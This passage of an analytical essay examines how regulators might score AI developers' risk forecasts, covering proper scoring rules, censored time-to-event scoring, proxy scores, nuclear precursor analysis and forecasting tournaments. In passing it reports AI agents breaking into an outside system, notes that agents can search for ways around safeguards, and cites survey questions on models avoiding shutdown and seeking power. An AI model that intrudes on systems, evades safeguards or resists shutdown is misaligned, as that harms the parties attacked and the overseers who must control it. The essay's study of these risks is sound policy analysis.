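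Counting all the probability within a certain distance of the right answer is a cruder way to give credit for closeness, and it makes the score improper. FluSight used a version of the log score that did this until its 2018/2019 edition. A developer might think there will be either two or four incidents, with equal probability. If the score counts all the probability within one of the actual number, the developer gets a perfect score by reporting that there will certainly be three, which it believes is impossible.

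It is also better to ask for the probability of each possible number of incidents than for an average. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate (the Poisson model), an average of three implies about a 5% chance of none and a 1% chance of eight or more. Seismologists have found this assumption unrealistic for earthquakes. Incidents at AI developers may well cluster too, because agents can share tools and stolen passwords. Clustering makes years with very few or very many incidents more likely.

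### Scoring a date that has not arrived

A developer might also forecast when one of its models will reach a capability threshold. Suppose that in January the developer gives a 10% chance that the model will reach it by the end of March, 30% by the end of June, 50% by the end of September and 60% by the end of December. Each is a yes-or-no forecast, so a resolver can add up four Brier scores. If the model reaches the threshold in August, the total is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.16, or 0.51. With ever shorter intervals, this sum becomes the continuous ranked probability score.

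If no model has crossed the threshold by December, it is a mistake to wait and meanwhile score only the forecasts whose events have happened. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) show why in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They simulated the failure times of 10,000 products, each the sum of three random waiting times, and compared five invented forecasters. One knew two of the three waiting times and used them correctly. Another had the same information but always expected products to fail too soon.

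After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the pessimist averaged 0.237 and the correct forecaster 0.315 (lower is better). The ranking was wrong because only early failures counted, so the best strategy was to forecast as if every failure would be early. A regulator that scored only the thresholds developers had already crossed would likewise reward a developer that always forecast early crossings.

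Their solution is to choose an end date in advance and score every forecast up to that date, whether or not the event has happened. With a cut-off at six months, the correct forecaster scored 0.232 and the pessimist 0.275. For the developer above, a year without a crossing gives 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.36, or 0.71. The developer's beliefs about later years don't affect the score, so the method also works for thresholds that no model ever reaches. In a log version of the rule, the loss when nothing has happened by the end date is minus the log of the probability the developer gave that outcome, here −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

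The choice of end date can change which of two imperfect forecasters looks better. In the simulation, a well-informed forecaster who always expected failures too late scored better than a less informed but unbiased one at six months, but worse at twelve. The result also covers only end dates fixed beforehand. It would not cover a developer that rewrites its safety policy and retires a threshold mid-year, because the developer would then be choosing the end date.

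Regulators should avoid asking for the average expected date. Two developers could agree completely about the next twelve months but disagree about the years after that. Their average dates would then differ, but nothing in the first year could show which was right. Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring method can fix this. They also prove that medians and other percentiles can be scored, so a regulator could ask for the date by which a crossing is 50% likely.

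The method works on real forecasts even when most of the events never happen. Three researchers at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology used it to compare two flood forecasting systems across 665 issue times. In over 81% of cases the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven-day forecast period, yet the two systems' scores still differed. AI developers will produce far fewer forecasts than this study had.

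### When the regulator acts on the forecast

So far the developer has cared only about its score. Suppose instead that a regulator will delay the developer's next model if the developer reports a 20% or greater chance that agents running on its existing models will break into an outside system this year. The delay would cost the developer $50 million. The developer also pays a penalty of $1 million times its Brier score, and it believes the true chance is 30%. The delay doesn't change that chance, and for simplicity, assume the developer can't change it either.

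If the developer reports 19%, its expected penalty rises by 0.11² × $1 million, or $12,100, but it saves $50 million by avoiding the delay. With a log score on the same scale, the increase would be about $35,000. The regulator would have to multiply the Brier score by more than $4.1 billion for the penalty to outweigh the delay. For a developer that believed 21%, the multiplier would have to exceed $125 billion because a much smaller lie would avoid the delay, and no penalty is large enough as the belief approaches 20%.

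Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes a "compensation rule" for this problem. The decision maker pays the expert an ordinary proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision the forecast leads to. In the example, the regulator could pay the developer $50 million if it delays the model, or charge the developer $50 million if it allows the launch. Under either scheme, the developer no longer cares which decision the regulator makes, so only the Brier penalty affects the developer's report. Boutilier proves that every proper rule for an expert with such a stake must include this deduction.

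Neither version would be easy to adopt. A developer facing a $50 million charge might decline to forecast. Boutilier adds conditions that make experts willing to take part, but the strongest can require payments as large as the expert's whole stake. A regulator could avoid paying by making forecasts compulsory, but the charge would then take away everything the company gained from launching on time. Paying companies to hold back risky models would be hard to defend to taxpayers. Boutilier's examples are a division head who forecasts demand for a product and a member of a hiring committee. He recommends choosing experts who share the decision maker's interests, have a small stake, or can be compelled to take part. Only compulsion seems likely to be available with an AI developer.

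The regulator would also have to know what a delay costs. Boutilier shows that if the regulator knows each of the expert's stakes to within some range, the expert can gain at most twice the width of that range by lying, or at most the width itself if the regulator picks the same point in every range. This is reassuring only when the range is narrow compared with the score. If the regulator paid $40 million for a delay that cost $50 million, the developer would still gain $10 million by avoiding the delay. Limiting the resulting lie to ten percentage points would take a penalty of $1 billion times the Brier score. If the regulator paid too much, the developer would have a reason to exaggerate the danger. The main source of information about the developer's costs is the developer itself.

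Boutilier finds that keeping the trigger level secret reduces the incentive to lie but does not remove it. Another option is to replace the trigger with a lottery in which a higher forecast makes a delay more likely. If the chance of a delay equals the reported probability, the developer saves an average of $500,000 for each percentage point it takes off its forecast. It would still report zero if the penalty were $1 million times the Brier score, but at $500 million times the score it would understate the risk by only five percentage points. This penalty is much smaller than the one the trigger required, but the lottery would sometimes force the regulator to make a decision it believed was wrong.

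### When the decision determines what can be scored

A different problem arises if the forecast concerns the new model itself. Suppose a developer reports a 40% chance of a serious incident if the model launches in June, and the regulator therefore blocks the launch. Nobody can then score the forecast, because the launch it was conditional on never happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) sets out rules that score a forecast according to both the action taken and the outcome, but they can score it only against an outcome that someone observes. Only forecasts reassuring enough to let a launch go ahead would therefore be tested.

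Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, show that a strictly proper score exists if the decision maker gives every possible decision some chance, whatever the forecast. They also cite an earlier proof that no such score exists if the forecast always determines the decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, explain that the decision maker divides the score by the probability of the decision it took. If a regulator followed the forecast 95% of the time and did the opposite 5% of the time, it would multiply the score by 20 whenever it did the opposite.

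This would mean launching one in twenty of the models that the regulator thought too dangerous, to give forecasters a reason to report honestly. That might be tolerable for minor decisions, such as which customers get early access to a model, but it is unacceptable when a launch could cause a catastrophe. Chen and Kash also assume that the forecaster doesn't care which decision the regulator makes, so their method does not remove the $50 million incentive.

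Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid random decisions by having the expert recommend an action as well as forecast its result. They find that an ordinary Brier score then rewards recommending whatever is easiest to predict. Suppose one safeguard has an even chance of preventing a minor incident and another is certain to fail. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25 for the better safeguard and zero for the useless one, so a developer minimizing its expected score would recommend the useless one.

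"Decision Scoring Rules" proves that a score that gets an expert to recommend the best action can also reward honesty about how well that action will turn out on average for the decision maker, but not about the probability of any particular outcome. Every such rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be bearing part of the public's gains and losses, for example through liability for a share of the harm, but the company could not pay after a catastrophe.

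A simpler approach is to keep the scored forecasts out of the launch decision. Developers could deposit their precursor forecasts with an auditor who opened them only after the outcomes were known. A developer would then no longer save $50 million by reporting 19%, though it might still distort its forecasts if it expected its record to influence later decisions. The regulator would have to decide on the launch without these forecasts.

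## When a precursor can stand in for a catastrophe

Suppose a developer forecasts its precursors honestly and accurately. How much this says about its catastrophe forecast depends on how closely the two events are linked. For any precursor,

P(catastrophe) = P(precursor) × P(catastrophe given precursor) + P(no precursor) × P(catastrophe given no precursor).

A precursor score checks only the forecast probability of the precursor. It doesn't check the forecast probability of catastrophe, either with or without the precursor.

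Suppose two developers each forecast a 20% chance that one of their agents will break into an outside system this year. Both think the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% if there is no break-in. If there is one, the first developer thinks the chance is 1% and the second thinks it is 0.05%. Their overall catastrophe forecasts are then 0.208% and 0.018%. They will get identical precursor scores, although the first thinks catastrophe is more than eleven times as likely as the second does.

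A precursor score is more useful when catastrophe cannot happen without the precursor. The last term in the equation is then zero, so catastrophe can't be more likely than the precursor. If a reliable forecast puts the precursor at 2%, the risk of catastrophe is at most 2%. But that limit is little help in checking a catastrophe forecast of 0.2%, and most precursors aren't necessary for every kind of catastrophe. For example, someone could use a model to engineer a pandemic without any agent breaking into anything.

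Frequent precursors also can't raise the estimated risk of catastrophe much when they occur. The equation implies that P(catastrophe given precursor) cannot exceed P(catastrophe) divided by P(precursor), so an event with a 50% chance of happening each year can at most double the estimated risk. Yet developers can build a scored record fastest on common events.

### Scoring a forecast against a proxy

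There is a way to score some forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the outcome with a proxy, which is a number between 0 and 1 that becomes available sooner. In the quadratic version, the forecaster's loss is the squared difference between the report r and the proxy T. If T has mean m and variance v, the expected loss is

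E[(r − T)²] = (r − m)² + v.

To see this, write r − T as (r − m) + (m − T) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because T − m does, so the expected score is (r − m)² + v. The forecaster can't change v, so the best report is m. The score therefore rewards honesty exactly when the proxy's expected value equals the true probability of the event. The proxy can be wrong on any particular question. If an event has a 30% chance, a proxy that is equally likely to be 20% or 40% works. The outcome itself also works, because it is 1 with probability 30% and 0 otherwise, and using it gives the ordinary Brier score.

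Witkowski and colleagues tested the idea on 426 forecasters and 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, which supplied geopolitical forecasts to American intelligence agencies. Their proxy was the forecasters' average forecast, moved further from 50% because each forecaster has only some of the available information. An average of 70%, for example, became about 84%. They tried to identify the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs. With 30 questions, they were right an estimated 73% of the time using the proxy, compared with 82% using real outcomes. With four or fewer questions, the proxy worked slightly better than real outcomes, probably because it is less noisy.

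Being able to use a precursor as the proxy would be very useful to a regulator with few resolved events. But if the precursor counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, its average is the probability of the precursor rather than of the catastrophe. In the example above, the break-in has a 20% chance of happening, so a developer would get the best expected score by reporting a 20% chance of catastrophe.

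The regulator could fix this by setting the proxy at 1% if a break-in happens and 0.01% if it doesn't. The average is then 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.01%, or 0.208%, which is the first developer's catastrophe forecast. The regulator could score that forecast at the end of the year without waiting for a catastrophe. But if the regulator set the proxy at 0.05% after a break-in, the first developer would do best by reporting 0.018%, even if it still believed the risk was 0.208%. The score would reward developers for matching the regulator's opinion about the link between break-ins and catastrophe. If the regulator already knew the right conditional probabilities, it would need only the precursor forecast and could calculate the catastrophe forecast itself.

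### Correcting an outcome that is sometimes wrong

Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, deal with a related problem, in which the scorer sees a report of the outcome that is sometimes wrong. Let a be the miss rate, the chance that the report is "no" when the event happened. Let b be the false alarm rate, the chance that it is "yes" when the event didn't happen. If S₁ and S₀ are the ordinary scores for a forecast when the event does and doesn't happen, the corrected scores are

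- after a report of "yes": [(1 − b)S₁ − aS₀] / (1 − a − b)
- after a report of "no": [(1 − a)S₀ − bS₁] / (1 − a − b).

Suppose a public register misses a serious incident in 30% of the years when a developer has one, and wrongly records one in 10% of the years when the developer doesn't. A developer that forecast a 30% chance of an incident would have a Brier score of 0.49 if one happened and 0.09 if not. Correcting for the register's error rates gives a score of 0.69 if the register shows an incident and about 0.023 if it doesn't. In a year with a real incident, the average corrected score is 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.023 = 0.49. In a year without one, the average is 0.09. The register's errors therefore cancel out on average, but the scores become noisier because the gap between the two possible results grows from 0.40 to 0.67.

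This could work well for precursors if auditors investigated a sample of cases thoroughly enough to estimate the register's error rates. Treating the precursor as a noisy report of catastrophe works much less well, because the miss rate would then be the chance that a year with a catastrophe had no break-in, and nobody can estimate that without any catastrophes on record.

The false alarm rate is easier to estimate, since it is just how often break-ins happen in years without a catastrophe, but the estimate would need to be very precise. On the first developer's figures, the true rate is 19.8%. If the regulator used 18.8%, the developer's best report would rise from about 0.2% to 1.5%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 160,000 years of records from one developer, even if its models never changed.

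The proof also requires that, once the true outcome is fixed, the forecaster's private information doesn't help predict the noisy report. Developers know too much about their own precursors to meet this condition. Suppose the first developer learns that its agents behave worse than it thought, and raises its estimate of a break-in from 20% to 30%. It should raise its catastrophe forecast to about 0.3%, but it would get the best expected result under the corrected score by reporting 13%.

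Liu and colleagues also show how to estimate error rates from other forecasters' reports, and their scores tracked accuracy well on 14 sets of real forecasts. However, the method needs many similar, independent questions, such as whether each of a journal's studies will replicate, while there are only a few distinct catastrophe questions. It also needs forecasters whose information is independent given the true answer, but AI developers read much of the same research.

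### How nuclear regulators estimate the link

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent decades estimating how close particular events came to a nuclear accident. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) dates the NRC's precursor programme to 1979. The programme grew out of a review of the Reactor Safety Study, which in 1975 estimated accident risks from the probabilities of separate failures. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks events at American plants by their conditional core damage probability, the chance that an event would have led to reactor core damage.

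In the original study, NRC analysts took the failures that had occurred as given and estimated the probability of the further failures needed to damage the core. Suppose a plant loses its main supply of cooling water and the first backup pump fails. If the second backup has a 1 in 25 chance of failing, and the operators then have a 1 in 20 chance of failing to cool the core another way, the conditional core damage probability is 1 in 500.

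Some precursors are faults that leave a plant more vulnerable for a while, and the analysts calculate how much these faults increase the risk. Suppose one of a plant's two emergency generators is out of order for three months. In that time there is a 1% chance of losing grid power, a 2% chance that the other generator fails and a 10% chance that the crew can't restore power in time. Multiplying these gives a 2 in 100,000 chance that all three happen. With both generators available, the risk would have been about fifty times lower, so the fault accounts for nearly all of it.

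The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts a fault as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. When an event such as a loss of cooling water starts a possible accident sequence, the threshold depends on the plant. The original study called an event significant if the probability of core damage given that event was above one in a thousand, according to the NRC's *RPA Meeting Minutes* (1983). The study found 52 significant events among 19,400 event reports. By 1999, the agency had a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year.

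For the programme's first estimate, the NRC added up conditional probabilities for events between 1969 and 1979 and got between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years. The earlier Reactor Safety Study had put the rate of core melt at about one in 20,000 reactor-years, at least thirty times lower. The definitions differ, since a core can suffer severe damage without melting completely. The precursor study also used standard models that left out individual plants' additional safety systems, which probably made its estimate too high.

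Even in nuclear power, the precursor estimate depended heavily on an actual accident. Novak's *Board Notification (BN-82-75)* lists three events as major contributors to the estimate, and one of them is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged the core. Because the damage actually happened, its conditional probability is one, so the accident counts as much as a thousand precursors at the threshold for significance.

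The two studies agreed better on the separate parts, such as how often accident sequences begin and how often safety functions fail when needed. Many of the precursor study's estimates of these were within a factor of ten of the earlier medians. One of the programme's aims was to test risk studies against real events, but according to an NRC description of those aims, its most reliable use was identifying important accident sequences.

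AI developers have nothing comparable to a reactor's tested safety systems. To give the Hugging Face break-in a conditional catastrophe probability, an analyst would have to estimate the chances that the agents would have gone on to more dangerous targets, that nobody would have stopped them, and that they could have caused mass harm. The analyst would have no long record of similar cases for any of these estimates. The failures are also less independent than those in a typical reactor, because an agent can search for ways around its safeguards, and one that has defeated one safeguard may well be able to defeat another.

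### Heinrich's accident triangle

A simpler approach would assume a fixed ratio between small accidents and large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, wrote that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion. If a similar ratio held for AI, a regulator could estimate how many catastrophes to expect by dividing the number of near misses by that ratio.

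Critics point out that nobody can check Heinrich's original records, and that the ratio varies between industries and kinds of accident. They also argue that the worst accidents often have different causes from minor ones. In 2005 a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overflowed with fuel, and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers. Better gloves and handrails reduce injuries but don't prevent that kind of overflow. The panel that reviewed the company's safety afterwards found that BP had wrongly treated falling injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

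Some evidence supports a weaker version of the triangle. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death later. This finding supports using minor incidents as a warning sign where deaths are common enough to test the link. It doesn't establish a constant ratio, and it provides little evidence about disasters that have never happened.

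For AI too, counting incidents such as the extortion operation that Anthropic reported would say little about a catastrophe with different causes.

### Which events would change forecasters' minds

Without a record of catastrophes, researchers can at least ask people how strong they think the link between a precursor and a catastrophe is. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that, over eight weeks of discussion, the median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and from 0.1% to 0.12% among the skeptics.

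The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. For each one, they gave the probability that the event would happen and their catastrophe forecast if it did. The researchers calculated the forecast for the case where it didn't. The table shows group medians for five of the questions. The medians in a row may come from different people, so they may not fit the equation at the start of this section.

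| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens / if not | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: catastrophe if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive model after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
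| Cyberattacks | 20% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% / 23.4% | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The METR question would narrow the disagreement between the two groups the most. But on average, knowing the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

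Almost all of the disagreement between that pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, is about how likely a catastrophe is with or without the METR finding, so a precursor score could settle little of it. Blake, a skeptic, gave the finding a 15% chance and put the risk of catastrophe at 0.22% if it happened and 0.196% if it didn't. Yael gave it a 31.5% chance and put the risk at 30.5% if it happened and 19.4% if it didn't. Their overall forecasts of catastrophe were 0.2% and 22.9%. Adopting Blake's forecast of the precursor would lower Yael's catastrophe forecast only to 21.1%, and adopting Yael's would leave Blake's at about 0.2%.

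Participants disagreed on the direction of some links. Several concerned participants said that the METR finding could make them less worried, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. The direction also varied on the question about deadly events. When participants had about an hour to answer, the concerned group's median forecast was lower if the events happened. In a ten-minute version, it was higher, at 37% compared with 23%. A regulator designing a proxy would struggle to decide whether such events should raise or lower the proxy's value.

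The cyberattack question is especially relevant to developers because most of their known serious incidents are intrusions. The median concerned participant would have forecast 21% whether the answer to that question was yes or no. But participants answered in 2023, three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and might see a closer link between cyberattacks and catastrophe today.

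For both groups, the most informative question to be resolved by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. Such questions may usefully summarize everything that happens before 2030, but they are about opinions rather than precursor events.

The results also show why it is difficult to use a crowd's forecast as a proxy for catastrophe. A developer that reported 0.1% would have a quadratic loss of almost zero if scored against the skeptics' final median, but about 0.04 if scored against the concerned group's. Researchers running a geopolitical tournament can eventually compare each crowd's forecast with what happened, but here the regulator would have to choose a crowd without being able to make that comparison.

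The study had only 22 participants, and the researchers recruited them because they disagreed. The researchers also tested questions one at a time and didn't ask how forecasts would change if several precursors happened together, though a set could be more informative than any single one. Existential catastrophe by 2100 is also more distant and extreme than many of the outcomes that developers assess.

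### A virology threshold that models crossed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covered a closer and better-defined event. In it, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists in early 2026 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting experiments.

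OpenAI's o3 model had reached the threshold by April 2025, though most participants thought AI wouldn't do so until after 2030. By the experts' own figures, the estimated risk should then have risen about fivefold.

A later survey provides a rough test of whether it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median forecast was still 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the panel was different and the definition also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Some respondents may not have known about o3's result, and others may have decided that the test was weaker evidence of real danger than the first panel had assumed.

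The survey was part of a study of a laboratory trial that measured a different precursor. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 12% of those with only the internet to complete all three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025. The actual figures were 6.6% (about five people) and 5.2% (about four). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the AI models.

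Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, the median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty didn't change their forecasts, 26 lowered them and nine raised them. The median estimate was 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

Two reasonable precursors of the same catastrophe therefore gave opposite signals about models from the same year. A regulator using the virology test would have concluded that the risk had risen fivefold, while one using the trial would have concluded that it had fallen slightly. Newer models may do better in a repeat of the trial, but the regulator would still have to decide how much weight to give each result.

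The link also depends on the safeguards in place when the precursor happens, so two developers could cross the same threshold and face quite different risks. In another of the 2025 study's scenarios, AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% with measures to stop people from bypassing models' safeguards, together with mandatory screening of customers and orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

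These studies measure what people believe about the link, and nobody can yet score those beliefs. But a regulator could require developers to publish their conditional forecasts in advance. A developer might say that the risk of a catastrophe is 0.3% now and would be 1.5% if one of its models passed a certain test. If a model then passed, the developer would have to raise its forecast to 1.5% or explain publicly what other evidence had changed its mind. Good evidence might be a laboratory trial in which the model gave novices no help. If the developer found a new reason to dismiss each test soon after a model passed it, the regulator would have reason to distrust its catastrophe forecast, even if it had predicted the test results well.

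## Whether accuracy on common events carries over to rare catastrophes

A developer that predicts precursor events well has shown some skill, and a regulator wants to know whether the same skill went into its catastrophe forecast. It may not have, even if the precursors and the catastrophe are closely linked. A break-in could be an excellent warning of something worse, while the people best at predicting break-ins might have little idea how likely the worse event is.

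### Three kinds of accuracy

Suppose serious incidents occur in 20 months out of 100. A forecaster who says 20% every month is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, which is statisticians' term for the ability to tell months with an incident from months without one. A forecaster who says 60% before every month with an incident and 50% before every other month discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

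A forecaster can do well on both measures and still be wrong about extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) sets a separate standard for forecasts of a quantity, such as rainfall or financial loss. Tail calibration requires outcomes to exceed very high thresholds as often as the forecasts implied, and by the amounts they implied. To check the frequency, an evaluator divides the number of times the outcome exceeded the threshold by the sum of the forecast probabilities that it would. A result well above one means the forecaster understated the danger.

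Allen and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee tail calibration. In one of their examples, put here in terms of temperature, each day's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 degrees. On half of the days, chosen at random, the forecaster spreads half of the probability evenly over that range but wrongly puts the other half between 10 and 20 degrees. On the remaining days, the misplaced half goes between −10 and 0. The errors cancel out in the usual check, because the temperature falls below the forecast's 10th percentile on 10% of days, below its 50th percentile on 50% of days, and so on. But the temperature exceeds 9 degrees on only 10% of days, while the forecasts give this an average probability of 30%.

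A stricter standard, auto-calibration, does carry over to the tail. It requires that whenever a forecaster issues a particular forecast, the outcomes follow exactly the distribution in that forecast. This requirement covers extreme outcomes by definition, so nobody can verify that a forecaster meets it without observing some. Allen and colleagues could test their methods on long records of European rainfall, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes.

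People also seem to handle very small probabilities differently from moderate ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overestimate their probability when asked to think about them. Somebody who reliably distinguishes a 20% chance from a 40% chance might therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about a 0.1% chance. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests letting forecasters practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. The regulator could use such a simulation to test a developer's forecasters if it knew the true probabilities. This would measure their skill with small probabilities more directly than precursor scores do, but it wouldn't test their knowledge of AI.

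### Two forecasters with the same record

Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, predict the cost of each year's most expensive AI incident. They agree about every amount up to $1 billion. Above that, Ann thinks that each tenfold increase in cost halves the probability, while Ben thinks it divides the probability by 20.

| Cost of the worst incident | Ann's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|
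| Over $10 million | 30% | 30% |
| Over $100 million | 5% | 5% |
| Over $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| Over $10 billion | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Over $100 billion | 0.25% | 0.0025% |

Ann thinks a catastrophe, defined as a loss of more than $100 billion, is a hundred times as likely as Ben does. Yet they will get identical scores on every question about losses up to $1 billion, under any scoring rule and for any number of years. An incident that cost more than $1 billion would help to show who was right, but both expect one only about once a century. If it cost less than $10 billion, it would favour Ben by a factor of only 1.9.

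Ann and Ben disagree about how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this question can be answered for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impact frequency depends on asteroid size, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. Nobody has a comparable model for AI incidents, which depend on technical progress and on how people respond to it.

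### What no scoring rule can measure

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no scoring rule can reliably show whether Ann or Ben is right about extreme losses.

The first part of the result concerns direct questions about the tail, such as "What is the largest possible loss?" Suppose losses usually come from a process that can't produce more than $1 billion, but there is a small chance, λ, that they come from one that can produce up to $100 billion. The correct answer is $100 billion whenever λ is above zero, however small. A scoring rule that always gave the correct answer the better expected score would have to favour "$1 billion" when λ is zero and "$100 billion" when λ is one. But the difference between the two expected scores changes linearly with λ, so the answers must tie at some value between zero and one. When λ is above zero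 but below that value, "$1 billion" gets the better expected score even though it is wrong. The same proof covers the tail index, which measures how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows.

Asking for a full probability distribution doesn't solve the problem. Call the true distribution G, and suppose a forecaster reports a mixture M, which gives weight 1 − λ to G and weight λ to a distribution F with a heavier tail. Write L(report, truth) for the expected loss under any proper scoring rule. Brehmer and Strokorb show that

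L(M, G) − L(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [L(G, F) − L(F, F)].

The proof uses only the fact that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. If M is the truth, reporting M must do at least as well as reporting G, and if F is the truth, reporting F must do at least as well as reporting M. The expected loss when M is the truth is a weighted average of the expected losses under F and G, and rearranging gives the limit. The right-hand side shrinks to zero as λ does, but the mixture keeps F's heavy tail for every λ above zero. With the log score and a λ of one in a million, a forecaster who gets the extremes completely wrong loses at most about a millionth of a nat per forecast. Allen and colleagues show that combining several scoring rules doesn't avoid the problem either.

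Most of this does not apply to a yes-or-no catastrophe forecast. The probability of a defined event is the average of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and Brehmer and Strokorb note that squared error can score averages. The Brier score therefore still rewards an honest forecast of a defined catastrophe, but only once somebody knows the outcome.

Part of the result does apply to claims that a catastrophe is impossible. No scoring rule can make the truthful answer to "Is this catastrophe possible at all?" always the best one, because answering means naming the largest possible outcome when the only outcomes are 0 (it doesn't happen) and 1 (it does). A developer's claim that some disaster cannot happen is therefore a matter for experts to debate rather than for a resolver to score.

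The theorem matters more if regulators ask developers to forecast the size of losses. Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that high percentiles and averages over the worst cases are easier to score than the shape of the extreme tail. A developer could report the loss it thinks has a 1% chance of being exceeded and the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. The pair has a proper scoring rule, though the average alone does not. Ann and Ben would give the same percentile, $1 billion, but very different averages. The regulator would still have to wait for a loss above $1 billion to learn much about whose average was better.

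### Judging forecasters only after a disaster

People tend to examine forecasts after something has gone badly wrong and ask who saw it coming. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this rewards those who always predict disaster. The paper simulated 10,000 outcomes, with two-thirds of the variation unpredictable. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance. Another, the "extremist", had the same information but added a large constant to every forecast. Across all cases, the well-informed forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. When the outcome was in the highest 5%, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35.

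The same thing happens with yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious incident each year, and one happens in ten years. A forecaster who always says 10% has a Brier score of 0.81 in the year of the incident, while one who always says 90% scores 0.01. Over the ten years, their totals are 0.90 and 7.30. An inquiry that looked only at the year of the incident would praise the worse forecaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate, since nobody checks their warnings in quiet years.

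Forecasters who don't exaggerate can face serious consequences. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

Lerch and colleagues find that the dilemma disappears in their simulation when outcomes are mostly predictable, but AI incidents don't seem to be. They recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster said rather than by what happened. An evaluator can also use a weighted score that counts only the part of a forecast about extreme outcomes, as long as it scores every period, including the quiet ones. One such score again ranked the well-informed forecaster ahead of the extremist, at 0.018 compared with 0.575 (lower is better). A regulator should therefore score a developer's forecasts on a fixed schedule, because scoring them only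 after incidents like the Hugging Face break-in would teach developers to overstate every precursor.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best direct evidence on whether short-run accuracy identifies good catastrophe forecasters comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

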